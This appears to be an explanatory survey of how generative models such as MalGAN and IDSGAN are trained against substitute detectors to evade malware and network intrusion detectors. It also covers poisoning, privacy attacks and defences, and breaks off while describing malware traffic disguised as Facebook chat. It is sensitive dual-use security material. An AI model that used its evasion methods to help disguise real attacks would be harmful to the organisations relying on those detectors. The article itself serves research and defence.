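# How generative models are used and corrupted to defeat intrusion detection and privacy protection

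## Generators, detectors and privacy protections: the background

A generative model is a program that learns the distribution of some data and produces new samples resembling it. The data may be photographs, prose, source code, or tables of network traffic or patient records. Security engineers use such models to generate additional attack data for training intrusion detectors when real examples are scarce. Data holders use them to produce artificial records that they can release in place of real ones.

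An attacker can manipulate generative models in two ways. They can train or prompt their own generator until it produces traffic, code or records that a detector classifies as harmless. They can also corrupt a generator that other people rely on, often by planting data it will learn from, so that it produces misleading samples or reveals information about the people whose data it was trained on.

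### Generative models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x, real or generated, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training is a contest over a single quantity:

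min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples and the second is over noise. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V, which pushes D(x) towards 1 for real samples and D(G(z)) towards 0 for generated ones, and adjusts the generator to lower V. It alternates between these adjustments on small batches of data. At the start, the generated samples are so crude that D(G(z)) is close to 0, and the second term then provides almost no gradient for training the generator. Training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead fixes this, because it provides stronger gradients early on and leads to the same end point.

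For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of the real data and q that of the generated data. With that discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator therefore does best when q equals p, and D then outputs 1/2 everywhere. This proof assumes that training can adjust the distributions directly. As Goodfellow noted in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), real GANs instead adjust the parameters of deep networks, where the convexity that the proof relies on is missing. In one common failure, the generator maps many noise values to the same sample and loses the variety of the data.

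If an attacker replaces the discriminator with a malware or intrusion detector, the same procedure trains the generator to produce samples that the detector classifies as benign. The first GAN attacks, MalGAN and IDSGAN, replaced the discriminator with a model trained to imitate the detector.

A diffusion model generates data by starting from pure random noise and removing a little of it at each step, using a neural network to predict the noise to remove. To train the network, a researcher adds a known amount of random noise to a real record and adjusts the network until it can predict that noise from the noisy record. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and co-authors and describes its spread from images to text and tables, the usual form of network records. Because generation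 is gradual, an attacker can adjust the unfinished sample at each step towards values that a detector scores as harmless.

A language model is a generative model of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the model generates new text by drawing one token after another. Program code and log files are also text, so the same model can write both. Liu and colleagues list log analysis, attack classification and the explanation of alerts among the uses of language models in intrusion detection. A user can steer a language model without retraining it, because a written instruction, called the prompt, shifts the probabilities.

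### How intrusion detection works

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches network traffic and raises alerts on attacks. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two approaches. Signature-based detection compares traffic with patterns of known attacks, such as a byte sequence from an exploit. It raises few false alarms but misses attacks for which nobody has written a signature. Anomaly-based detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can catch unknown attacks but raises more false alarms.

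Engineers also train classifiers on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary traffic. These classifiers learn subtler patterns than hand-written rules can capture, but they depend on known attacks more than their headline scores suggest. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four classifiers and set each to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic. All four detected at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data. Zaro then retrained them with one family left out at a time. Average detection of the missing family fell to 76.2% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and to 22.8% for a transformer, a type of neural network. Two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worse, averaging 10.5% and 4.6%, because harmless traffic also includes many unusual connections.

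Most learned detectors work on flow records rather than raw packets. A flow record summarises one connection as a row of numbers, such as its duration, the bytes sent each way and the gaps between packets. A program called a flow meter creates the record by grouping packets that share the same pair of addresses, the same ports and the same protocol. LycoSTand, a flow meter described in *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025), sets all features to zero when a connection begins, updates them with each packet and writes out a row of 82 features. A classifier then turns the row into a score, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Because the record contains timing and volume but none of the content, the classifier can also score encrypted traffic.

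CICFlowMeter, a widely used flow meter, did not treat a TCP reset, a packet that aborts a connection, as the end of a flow, and a timing flaw could swap source and destination. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) adds that even the patched tool lacks the standard active timeout that operational flow meters use to close the record of a long connection after a fixed time. The same traffic can therefore yield different records in a laboratory and in a company's network.

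Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, report that only a fraction of monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. A successful attack on a learned classifier from that period is therefore mainly evidence about a research model, and only indirectly about deployed defences.

### The public datasets

Traffic captured from working networks contains confidential data and must be labelled by experts, so researchers use public datasets. Three of these datasets appear often in the literature on attacking detectors.

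NSL-KDD is the oldest of these datasets. According to IEEE's *NSL-KDD* page, researchers at the University of New Brunswick released it in 2009, but its records derive from traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA simulated in 1998. Each record has 41 features, and the attacks fall into four families: denial of service, probing, gaining access from outside, and gaining higher privileges from an ordinary account. The dataset is a cleaned version of KDD'99, which had so many duplicate records that a classifier could score well on the frequent attacks alone. The researchers ran 21 trained classifiers over KDD'99, and all 21 correctly labelled about 98% of the training records and 86% of the test records. The university warns that the cleaned version may not represent real networks well, and its page now lists the dataset as unavailable.

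The University of New South Wales produced the UNSW-NB15 dataset in 2015, using a commercial traffic generator in a laboratory. It captured 100 gigabytes of traffic, including nine types of attack, and derived 49 features from it. Later users found mislabelled records and traces of the simulation.

CIC-IDS2017 contains network traffic captured from 3 to 7 July 2017, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page. Software imitated 25 users while the researchers attacked the test network from Tuesday to Friday, and CICFlowMeter extracted more than 80 features per connection. Other researchers have since found duplicated packets, badly constructed flows and wrong labels, and have released corrected versions. These versions still need cleaning. Zaro started with almost 2.1 million corrected flows and discarded 384,774, nearly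 all exact duplicates.

The newest of the three datasets is thus more than nine years old, and the oldest is based on traffic from 28 years ago. Their dominance also depends on which venues and years are surveyed. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found that most used data collected for the study. CIC-IDS2017 appeared in 29% of the papers, mostly in its uncorrected form, and NSL-KDD in only three. Surveys that cover less selective venues and longer periods still rank NSL-KDD among the most popular datasets. An evasion result on any of these datasets shows that a particular model fails on particular old records, and extending the finding to a present-day network requires further evidence.

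### Synthetic data, federated learning and differential privacy

Synthetic data are generated records that an organisation uses or releases in place of real ones. Liu and colleagues mention Table-GAN, a GAN designed to produce artificial tables that expose less of the original data when shared. Synthetic data can still compromise privacy, because a generator may memorise an unusual record and reproduce it. It may also allow membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. If the data came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

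Federated learning is used before release, when several organisations want to train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it on local records and returns the changed parameters. The server then averages these, usually giving more weight to participants with more records, and the average becomes the model for the next round. Because the raw records stay with their owners, the server cannot inspect the data behind an update, and a dishonest participant can exploit this.

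Differential privacy differs from both in being a mathematical guarantee about a procedure. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a program that publishes a noisy statistic, and let A and B be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) ∈ S]

A and B can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. When ε is 0, the output does not depend on anyone's record and is useless. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. The maximum factor rises to 2.72 at ε = 1 and to about 22,000 at ε = 10, which protects very little. A looser version of the definition adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

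Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one, so the hospital can satisfy ε-differential privacy by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, which matters little for a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 unusable. Engineers can train a model under the same guarantee by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding noise, which limits how well membership inference can work.

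NIST, the US standards institute, notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but a lack of standards makes vendors' claims hard to judge. For example, a vendor may promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on how to assess such claims.

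In the hospital example, somebody still holds the true records. Local differential privacy removes the need to trust a central record-keeper, because each person randomises their own report before sending it. The inequality then applies to one person's report and compares its probability under any two true answers the person might have.

The classic example of local differential privacy is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In a common version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the method satisfies local differential privacy with ε = ln 3, about 1.1.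 No single answer proves what is true of the respondent, but the answers together can be used to estimate how many people's true answer is yes. If a share y of respondents say "yes", the estimated true share is 2y − 1/2. With 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 people, that comes to 30%. The estimate is less precise than one from honest direct answers, with a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points instead of 1.4. The formula also assumes that everyone tossed the coin and followed the result.

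### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a detector already in use, without changing the detector. An input altered so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker plants data that the model will learn from. Some poisoning simply makes the model worse. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present, and then produces the output the attacker wants. An attacker can use a generator to disguise an attack for evasion or to make poisoned records.

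How much the attacker knows matters as much as the timing. Ennaji and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's structure, parameters and training data, and can compute exactly which small change lowers the detector's score fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between. Against a NIDS, a grey-box attacker often knows which features the flow meter computes but not the model that scores them.

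Black-box attackers can send many inputs to a detector, record its outputs and train a substitute detector to reproduce them. They can then attack the substitute with white-box methods and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. This method needs many queries, and each query to a live system risks alerting someone to the attack.

### Detection rate and attack success rate

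The detection rate is the share of attacks on which a detector raises an alert. It means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that also triggers an alert, since a system that flags everything detects every attack. Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm staff with false alarms. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that with 100 harmless connections for every attack, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects.

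A high summary score can hide poor detection at low false-positive rates. In one of Zaro's tests, a classifier that had never trained on port scans scored a random port scan above a random harmless connection about 95% of the time, but it detected only 10% of the scans at a 1% false-positive rate.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. For evasion, that is the share of altered malicious inputs that the detector labels harmless; for a backdoor, it is the share of inputs containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. Studies of evasion differ in whether they count all malicious inputs or only those the detector caught before alteration. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious records, and after alteration catches only 450 of those 900 and still misses the other 100, the success rate is 55% of all the records but 50% of those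 caught before. The first method includes records the detector already missed, so it can make an attack on a weak detector look more effective than it was.

### Feature space and problem space

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input, but an attacker has to send packets or run a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this gap. The problem space is the set of real objects. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a list of numbers x = φ(z), a point in feature space. A feature-space attack searches for a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. However, φ usually has no inverse, so there may be no real object whose features are x + δ.

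For a connection that carries 8,000 bytes in 10 packets over 2 seconds, the flow meter records a rate of 4,000 bytes per second and an average packet size of 800 bytes. If the classifier treats rates below 500 as harmless, an attacker working in feature space can evade it by overwriting 4,000 with 400. But no sequence of packets could produce the resulting row, because 8,000 bytes in 2 seconds is 4,000 bytes per second. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) therefore treats the rate and the average size as related features, which an attacker must recompute after changing the columns they are calculated from.

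To reach 400 in real traffic, the attacker must stretch the connection to 20 seconds or send a tenth of the data. Stretching the connection lengthens the gaps between packets and cuts the packet rate from 5 per second to 0.5. Either change may raise the classifier's suspicion score again. A long enough pause will make the flow meter close the record and open a new one. Sending less data may leave the theft incomplete, and a flood at a tenth of its speed may no longer overwhelm its target.

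Programs pose the same problem. The Android malware detector DREBIN describes an app by the presence or absence of components such as permissions and web addresses. Changing the entry for "may send text messages" from 1 to 0 is easy in feature space, but malware that earns money by sending premium-rate texts stops working without that permission. Adding harmless components is safer than removing harmful ones, though an added function call needs valid parameters and supporting code, which change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. If x is the app's original feature vector and δ is the intended change, the modified app has features x + δ + η, where η may help or hinder the attacker.

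They also require that a real attack use only changes available to the attacker, and that the altered object still do its job, look plausible to a human inspector and survive routine preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. Success in feature space, under the constraints these requirements impose there, is necessary but not sufficient for success in problem space, which is why *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes feature-space success rates as systematically too high. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which altered records without enforcing dependencies between features, acknowledges that breaking them yields records no real flow could generate.

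Zaro checked altered flow records against eight arithmetic identities, such as the one for bytes per second, and found that 74% to 93% broke an identity involving a changed feature, depending on the method and the size of the change. Recomputing the dependent columns did not systematically weaken the attacks, so inconsistent arithmetic does not by itself explain why they succeed. Correct arithmetic also does not guarantee that real packets could produce the record. To establish that, an attacker has to generate the traffic and run it through the flow meter.

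## MalGAN and IDSGAN: generators trained against a copy of the detector

MalGAN is a GAN that disguises malware from a detector. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) assumed that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can obtain its verdict on any program, but does not know the type of classifier or its parameters. They trained a substitute detector to copy the verdicts and used it in place of an ordinary GAN's discriminator. In 2018, IDSGAN applied the same method to network records. Detection fell almost to zero in both experiments, but researchers who later re-implemented MalGAN got results ranging from near-total evasion to no evasion at all.

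### How MalGAN changes a program's features

Hu and Tan represented each program as a vector m of 160 bits. Each bit stands for one system function, such as WriteFile, which Windows programs use to write data to a file. The bit is 1 if the program calls that function and 0 if it does not.

The generator is a small neural network. Its input is m together with ten random numbers, written z, and its output is a vector o of 160 numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding each number at 0.5 gives a vector of bits, o', which marks the functions to add. The altered description is

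m' = m OR o'

A bit of m' is therefore 1 if it is 1 in m, o' or both. The generator can add a function call but never remove one, because removal may break the malware. The random numbers let the generator produce many disguises for one program.

Suppose there are only five functions and m = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). If the generator outputs o = (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.7), rounding gives o' = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), so m' = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). The program keeps its calls to the first and third functions, even though the generator's values for them were low, and gains calls to the second and fifth.

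Because o is rounded, a slight change in it, say from 0.70 to 0.69, leaves m' unchanged and provides no gradient for training the generator. Hu and Tan therefore trained it on a smooth version, G(m, z) = max(m, o), which takes the larger of the two values in each position. In the example, this gives (1, 0.8, 1, 0.1, 0.7). The first and third values stay at 1 whatever the generator outputs, but the other three change with its output and so provide a gradient. If calling the fifth function makes the program look more suspicious, training lowers the 0.7, and once it drops below 0.5 the call disappears from m'.

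### The substitute detector

The attacker sees only the real detector's verdicts, which provide no gradient either. The substitute detector is a neural network that does provide one. Its output D(x) is the estimated probability that program x is malware, and training minimises

L_D = −E[log(1 − D(x))] − E[log D(x)]

The first average is over programs that the real detector labels harmless, and the second is over programs that it labels malware, regardless of what the programs actually are. If the real detector labels a malicious program harmless, the substitute learns to do the same.

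Training the generator minimises

L_G = E[log D(G(m, z))]

over real malware and random noise. The logarithm is −0.11 when D is 0.9 and −4.6 when D is 0.01, so the generator lowers its loss by making the substitute more confident that the malware is harmless. This has the same form as the generator's half of the original GAN objective, with the same weak gradients early in training.

At each training step, the attacker generates altered versions of a batch of malware, adds a batch of harmless programs and runs them all through the real detector to get labels. The attacker trains the substitute on these labels, then updates the generator. This way, the substitute keeps learning how the real detector responds to the generator's latest output.

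Hu and Tan tested how much retraining the substitute matters by adapting an older method from Grosse and co-authors, which adds one feature at a time, always choosing the one most likely to change the detector's classification. With full access to a neural network detector, that method had caused misclassification rates of 40% to 84%. Hu and Tan used it to attack a random forest through a substitute trained once, on unaltered programs. The forest still detected 90.96% of the altered malware in the test set, because the substitute poorly predicted how the forest would classify programs unlike the substitute's training data. Retraining the substitute on altered programs reduced detection to 46.18% on the training set, but only to 90.12% on the test set. Retraining on fresh labels therefore does not fully explain MalGAN's success. Hu and Tan attribute the rest to the generator, which can learn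 more complex changes than a method that adds one feature at a time.

### MalGAN's results

Hu and Tan downloaded 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, about 30% of them malware. They attacked a random forest, logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine, a small neural network and a vote among these five. In one experiment, the detector and MalGAN trained on the same 80% of the programs, and in the other, each trained on a separate 40%. The remaining 20% was the test set in both. The table shows the percentage of test malware that each detector caught.

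| Detector | Shared data: original | Shared data: altered | Separate data: original | Separate data: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38 | 0.19 | 94.95 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 92.27 | 0.00 | 91.81 | 0.01 |
| Decision tree | 93.98 | 0.16 | 91.97 | 2.11 |
| Support vector machine | 93.13 | 0.00 | 92.78 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 94.89 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 0.00 |
| Vote | 95.64 | 0.00 | 94.45 | 0.00 |

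The tree-based detectors did slightly better than the others, probably because they are harder for a neural network to copy. Hu and Tan expected the results of real attacks to fall between those of the two experiments, since attackers and antivirus companies get some of their samples from the same public sources. They reported no false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many harmless programs the detectors flagged to achieve their original scores.

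### IDSGAN and network records

MalGAN's rule against removing features suits yes-or-no features. But many features of a network record are quantities, such as the number of bytes or the share of failed connections, which an attacker might want to lower as well as raise. IDSGAN instead divides each attack type's features into functional ones, which the attack needs and the generator must not change, and the rest, which the generator can change freely.

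The NSL-KDD dataset has 41 features in four groups. Nine describe the connection itself, such as its duration and protocol, and thirteen describe its content, such as the number of failed logins. Another nine summarise traffic over the previous two seconds, and ten summarise recent connections to the same host. For denial-of-service attacks, IDSGAN keeps the features of the connection itself and the two-second features unchanged and can alter the other 23. For attacks that gain remote access or higher privileges, it keeps the features of the connection itself and the content features unchanged and can alter the other 19. The paper treats these two attack types as one group because the dataset contains few examples of either, and it does not test probing attacks.

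IDSGAN is a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. This tends to make training more stable, because the generator still receives a useful gradient when its samples are easy to recognise. The discriminator again serves as the substitute for the real detector, learning to give high scores to records the detector labels as attacks and low scores to records it labels as normal. The generator learns to alter attack records so that they receive lower scores.

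The designers tested seven detectors. They then repeated the test with 12 more features fixed for denial of service and nine more for the break-in attacks. The table gives the percentage of attack records detected.

| Detector | Denial of service: original | Altered | Altered, 12 more fixed | Break-ins: original | Altered | Altered, 9 more fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.37 | 0.04 | 25.66 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
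| Naive Bayes | 84.94 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 6.19 | 0.71 | 4.96 |
| Neural network | 82.70 | 1.56 | 48.44 | 4.54 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | 79.85 | 1.23 | 34.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | 75.13 | 0.38 | 10.49 | 12.66 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 73.28 | 1.32 | 25.98 | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 77.22 | 0.92 | 70.97 | 5.69 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The denial-of-service results are striking, but the break-in results mean little because even the best detector missed 87% of the unaltered break-ins. The IDSGAN paper measures success as the proportional fall in detection, so it reports 100% against logistic regression, although detection fell only from 0.64% to zero.

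The attack was less effective when the generator could alter fewer features. With 11 features left to alter instead of 23, the k-nearest-neighbours detector, which labels a record by its most similar training examples, still caught 70.97% of the denial-of-service records. But fixing more features is not a reliable defence. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes a gradient-based attack on an NSL-KDD classifier that succeeded almost half the time when the attacker controlled just five randomly chosen features. That test used the most representative records of each attack, so its success did not depend on picking records that already looked nearly normal.

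### What the attacker has to know and do

MalGAN outputs a list of 160 bits, and IDSGAN outputs a row of a table. Neither experiment produced a working program or a packet trace, so both are feature-space attacks. In *Training GANs to Generate Adversarial Examples Against Malware Classification*, Labaca Castro, Schmitt and Dreo Rodosek (2019) considered it unrealistic to assume that the attacker can identify every feature. They also doubted that a disguise based on system functions alone would fool a real malware classifier.

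Labaca Castro and colleagues proposed a GAN that edits the program file itself. It applies ten edits in sequence, each chosen from nine kinds, which allows about 3.5 billion sequences. The target was a classifier based on decision trees that used 2,350 features, including file headers and text strings. They described their results as preliminary and published no evasion rate for this design, so it shows how MalGAN might extend to real files but not how well that would work.

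Hu and Tan addressed the problem of an attacker not knowing which features a detector uses. An attacker who suspects that it uses function names could swap the names listed in a malicious file with those in a harmless one and see whether the verdicts change. This can confirm that the detector uses function names, but finding out exactly which 160 functions it uses would be much harder.

*A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) describes a follow-up called Improved MalGAN, which drops the assumption that the generator and detector use identical features. Each uses a different list of functions, and Improved MalGAN needs only one malware sample instead of a large collection. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), it also runs the detector in a separate process that returns only verdicts to the attacker's program.

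MalGAN also needs many verdicts from the detector. In the experiment with shared data, Hu and Tan trained it on 60% of their programs, which included roughly 32,000 pieces of malware. The random forest's detection rate approached zero after about 40 passes through the data. If each pass covered all the malware, that comes to about 1.3 million verdicts on altered programs, in addition to those on harmless ones. Getting a verdict on a feature vector takes almost no effort in a laboratory, but outside it an attacker would have to turn each vector into a file that the detector could scan. An attacker with a copy of an antivirus product could run those scans privately, but the vendor of a hosted detector could limit or log them.

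*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) points out that IDSGAN also gave the attacker half of the NSL-KDD training set and the detector the other half. An outsider would rarely have so much data from the same network. Training the detector on only half the set may also have weakened it before the attack began.

The rules for altering records are loose as well. In the break-in tests, IDSGAN's generator could change both the share of recent connections that went to the same service and the share that went to other services. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) notes that these two shares must add up to 1. That paper's own rules allowed changes to only 29 columns of the recoded dataset and mostly let values only increase. In tests of several older attack methods, *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found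 that up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, and that excluding them reduced the measured vulnerability of classifiers by 52% to almost 100% for most attacks.

NSL-KDD's age makes it hard to check whether an altered record still describes a working attack, because a similar network built today would have newer hardware and software that behave differently from the machines simulated in 1998. The dataset's normal traffic also no longer resembles modern traffic, so a record that passes as normal in NSL-KDD might stand out on a current network.

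### Attempts to repeat MalGAN

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, rebuilt MalGAN and used it against neural networks that classify Android apps. On the DREBIN dataset, reduced to its 500 most informative features, the detector recognised every altered malicious app, including some it had missed before they were altered. On a collection of 398 apps described by the permissions they request, 77% of the altered malware evaded detection, compared with 12% of the unaltered malware. That collection had only about 50 malicious apps available for testing, so the 77% is a rough figure.

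MalGAN altered an average of 227 of the 500 DREBIN features and 164 of the 330 permissions in the smaller collection. Because the method only adds features, a typical app in the smaller collection would request 164 extra permissions, which a human reviewer would probably notice. MalGAN's loss function has no penalty for adding features, so training doesn't discourage the generator from adding more than it needs to evade the detector. Podschwadt and Takabi suggested including such a penalty, and thought that a larger generator or more stable GAN training might improve the result on DREBIN.

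Six years later, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) reran MalGAN in *Mal-D2GAN* under conditions closer to the original. They described 20,000 Windows programs by 160 features and attacked eight kinds of detector. Logistic regression caught only 0.43% of the altered test malware, much as in the original experiment, but the random forest caught 31.80%, a neural network 37.15% and k-nearest neighbours 61.31%.

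Part of this gap may come from shorter training. Hoang and colleagues trained for 20 passes, each with less data because they had a ninth as many programs. Hu and Tan allowed up to 100 passes and needed about 40 to defeat their random forest. The results show that MalGAN is sensitive to how it is trained, but not that the original numbers were wrong. Hoang and colleagues also used MalGAN as the baseline for their own method, and a poorly trained baseline makes a new method look better.

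Hoang and colleagues' method, Mal-D2GAN, adds a second network beside the substitute. The substitute imitates the real detector, while the second network learns to tell generated malware from harmless programs, like the discriminator in an ordinary GAN. The generator has to fool both, which pushes it towards feature vectors that resemble those of harmless programs. Mal-D2GAN's loss functions also use squared errors instead of logarithms. After the same short training, none of the eight detectors caught more than 2.38% of the altered test malware. This is a large improvement over MalGAN, but Hoang and colleagues also worked only with feature vectors.

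### Retraining and other defences

The obvious defence is to collect the disguised samples, label them as malware and retrain the detector. Hu and Tan tried this with their random forest, and the retrained forest caught 100% of the samples that had fooled it. They then retrained MalGAN against the new forest, and detection fell back to zero within one pass through the data. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same result.

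Hu and Tan concluded that antivirus companies would always lag behind, because collecting and labelling new malware takes much longer than retraining MalGAN. This assumes that the attacker can query each new version of the detector as freely as the last. The 100% detection rate also suggests that all samples from one generator share a recognisable pattern, so an attacker who does not keep retraining would soon lose the advantage.

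The retraining cycle also worked less well for the attacker when Hoang and colleagues repeated it. After they retrained the detectors and then MalGAN, the random forest still caught 16.96% of the new samples and k-nearest neighbours caught 87.29%. Mal-D2GAN's new samples evaded the retrained detectors more often. Four of the five detectors caught less than 1% of them, and the fifth, k-nearest neighbours, caught 14.66%.

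Retraining can also damage a detector. Chaitou, Robert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threats to Adversarial Training for IDSs and Mitigation* that defenders usually label a generated record as an attack because it started as one, without running the traffic it describes. If the generator changed something essential, the record may describe harmless activity. A detector trained on such records will raise more false alarms, so the defenders have in effect poisoned their own training data. Running every generated attack to check it would remove the risk, but would be impractical at the usual scale of retraining.

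An altered attack can end up identical to a normal record in the dataset, so the detector has to learn contradictory labels even though both records are labelled correctly. Chaitou and colleagues propose deleting such normal records or relabelling them as attacks, and focusing the retraining on the attacks that are easiest to turn into such records. They report that this considerably reduced the success of GAN-based evasion. But relabelling teaches the detector to raise alarms on some traffic that is known to be harmless.

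A detector trained on one kind of adversarial example may still fail against another. After Podschwadt and Takabi trained their permission-based detector on examples from a gradient-based attack, that attack's evasion rate fell from 100% to 7.8%, but MalGAN's fell only from 77.1% to 62.5%. Combining three differently built neural networks lowered MalGAN's evasion rate to 12.5%, but several gradient-based attacks still succeeded every time. Randomly switching off features gave no protection against MalGAN and made the detector miss 85.6% of unaltered malware.

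Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020), in *NAttack!*, tested the opposite case, in which the detector learns from GAN-made examples and then faces a gradient-based attack. They trained a GAN on six million records of security alerts and used its discriminator as the detector. It recognised about nine in ten examples in a mixture of real test attacks and the generator's own samples. They then altered 1,000 attack records in 500 steps, which could shift a feature by at most 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, and 41% of the time when they left the three most influential features unchanged. This attacker could compute gradients from the detector itself, which put it in a much stronger position than MalGAN's attacker.

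A more recent defence, described in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026), combines several of these ideas. Seven classifiers assess each record, and another model combines their outputs into one verdict. If the verdict is "harmless", the record goes to an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct harmless records. A large reconstruction error means the record is unlike normal traffic, so the system raises an alert. The classifiers are also trained on adversarial examples. The system detected 87.55% of GAN-altered attacks on NSL-KDD and 91.24% on UNSW-NB15.

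These figures are hard to compare with IDSGAN's because the attack was weaker. The generator learned to fool its own discriminator and three simple classifiers, but Soltani and colleagues did not retrain it against the finished defence, as Hu and Tan's attacker would have done. Some undefended classifiers also did well against the attack. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. On NSL-KDD, plain k-nearest neighbours had an F1 score of 76.30% against the GAN, compared with 77.24% for the full defence. On UNSW-NB15, k-nearest neighbours scored 81.99%, higher than the defence's 79.84%.

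The autoencoder may also add false alarms. Soltani and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of its errors on their validation data. If those data contain only harmless traffic, it would flag about one in 20 harmless records.

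## Malware traffic that imitates Facebook chat

In *Bringing a GAN to a Knife-Fight*, Rigaki and Garcia (2018) used a GAN to control the traffic of a real malicious program while a real security system tried to block it. MalGAN and IDSGAN altered only lists of features. Rigaki and Garcia's GAN learned the size, duration and spacing of connections from a recording of Facebook chat, and the malware shaped its own connections to match. After the GAN had trained enough, the security system no longer blocked the malware, although more than a third of the time the system had too little traffic to decide.

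### The malware and the generator

A remote-access trojan is a malicious program that lets an attacker control an infected computer from elsewhere. The infected computer regularly contacts the attacker's server to collect commands and return results, an exchange called command-and-control (C2) traffic. Rigaki and Garcia ran Flu, an open-source trojan, on a Windows 7 virtual machine in their laboratory and put its server in Amazon's cloud. Flu normally pauses for three seconds between steps, and this regularity makes its traffic easy to recognise.

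For training data, Rigaki and Garcia recorded two people chatting on Facebook on and off for about a day, exchanging text, images, links and documents. The recording contained 217 flows. They extracted each flow's size in bytes, its duration and the time gap to the neighbouring flow.

Chat traffic comes in bursts separated by silences. A generator that produced each flow independently could match the average size and spacing of the flows but miss the bursts. Rigaki and Garcia therefore built both the generator and the discriminator as recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and retain information about earlier items.

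Before each connection, the modified Flu program requested three numbers from the generator. These set the size to which it padded its message, how long it kept the connection open and how long it waited before starting another. Flu continued to reach its server and receive commands while its traffic was disguised.

### How the detector classified the traffic

The detector, the Stratosphere Linux IPS (Slips), ran on a router between the infected machine and the internet. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) blocks suspicious traffic as well as raising alerts. Rigaki and Garcia set Slips to block everything that did not resemble Facebook chat. Slips examined only the traffic's behaviour, not its content.

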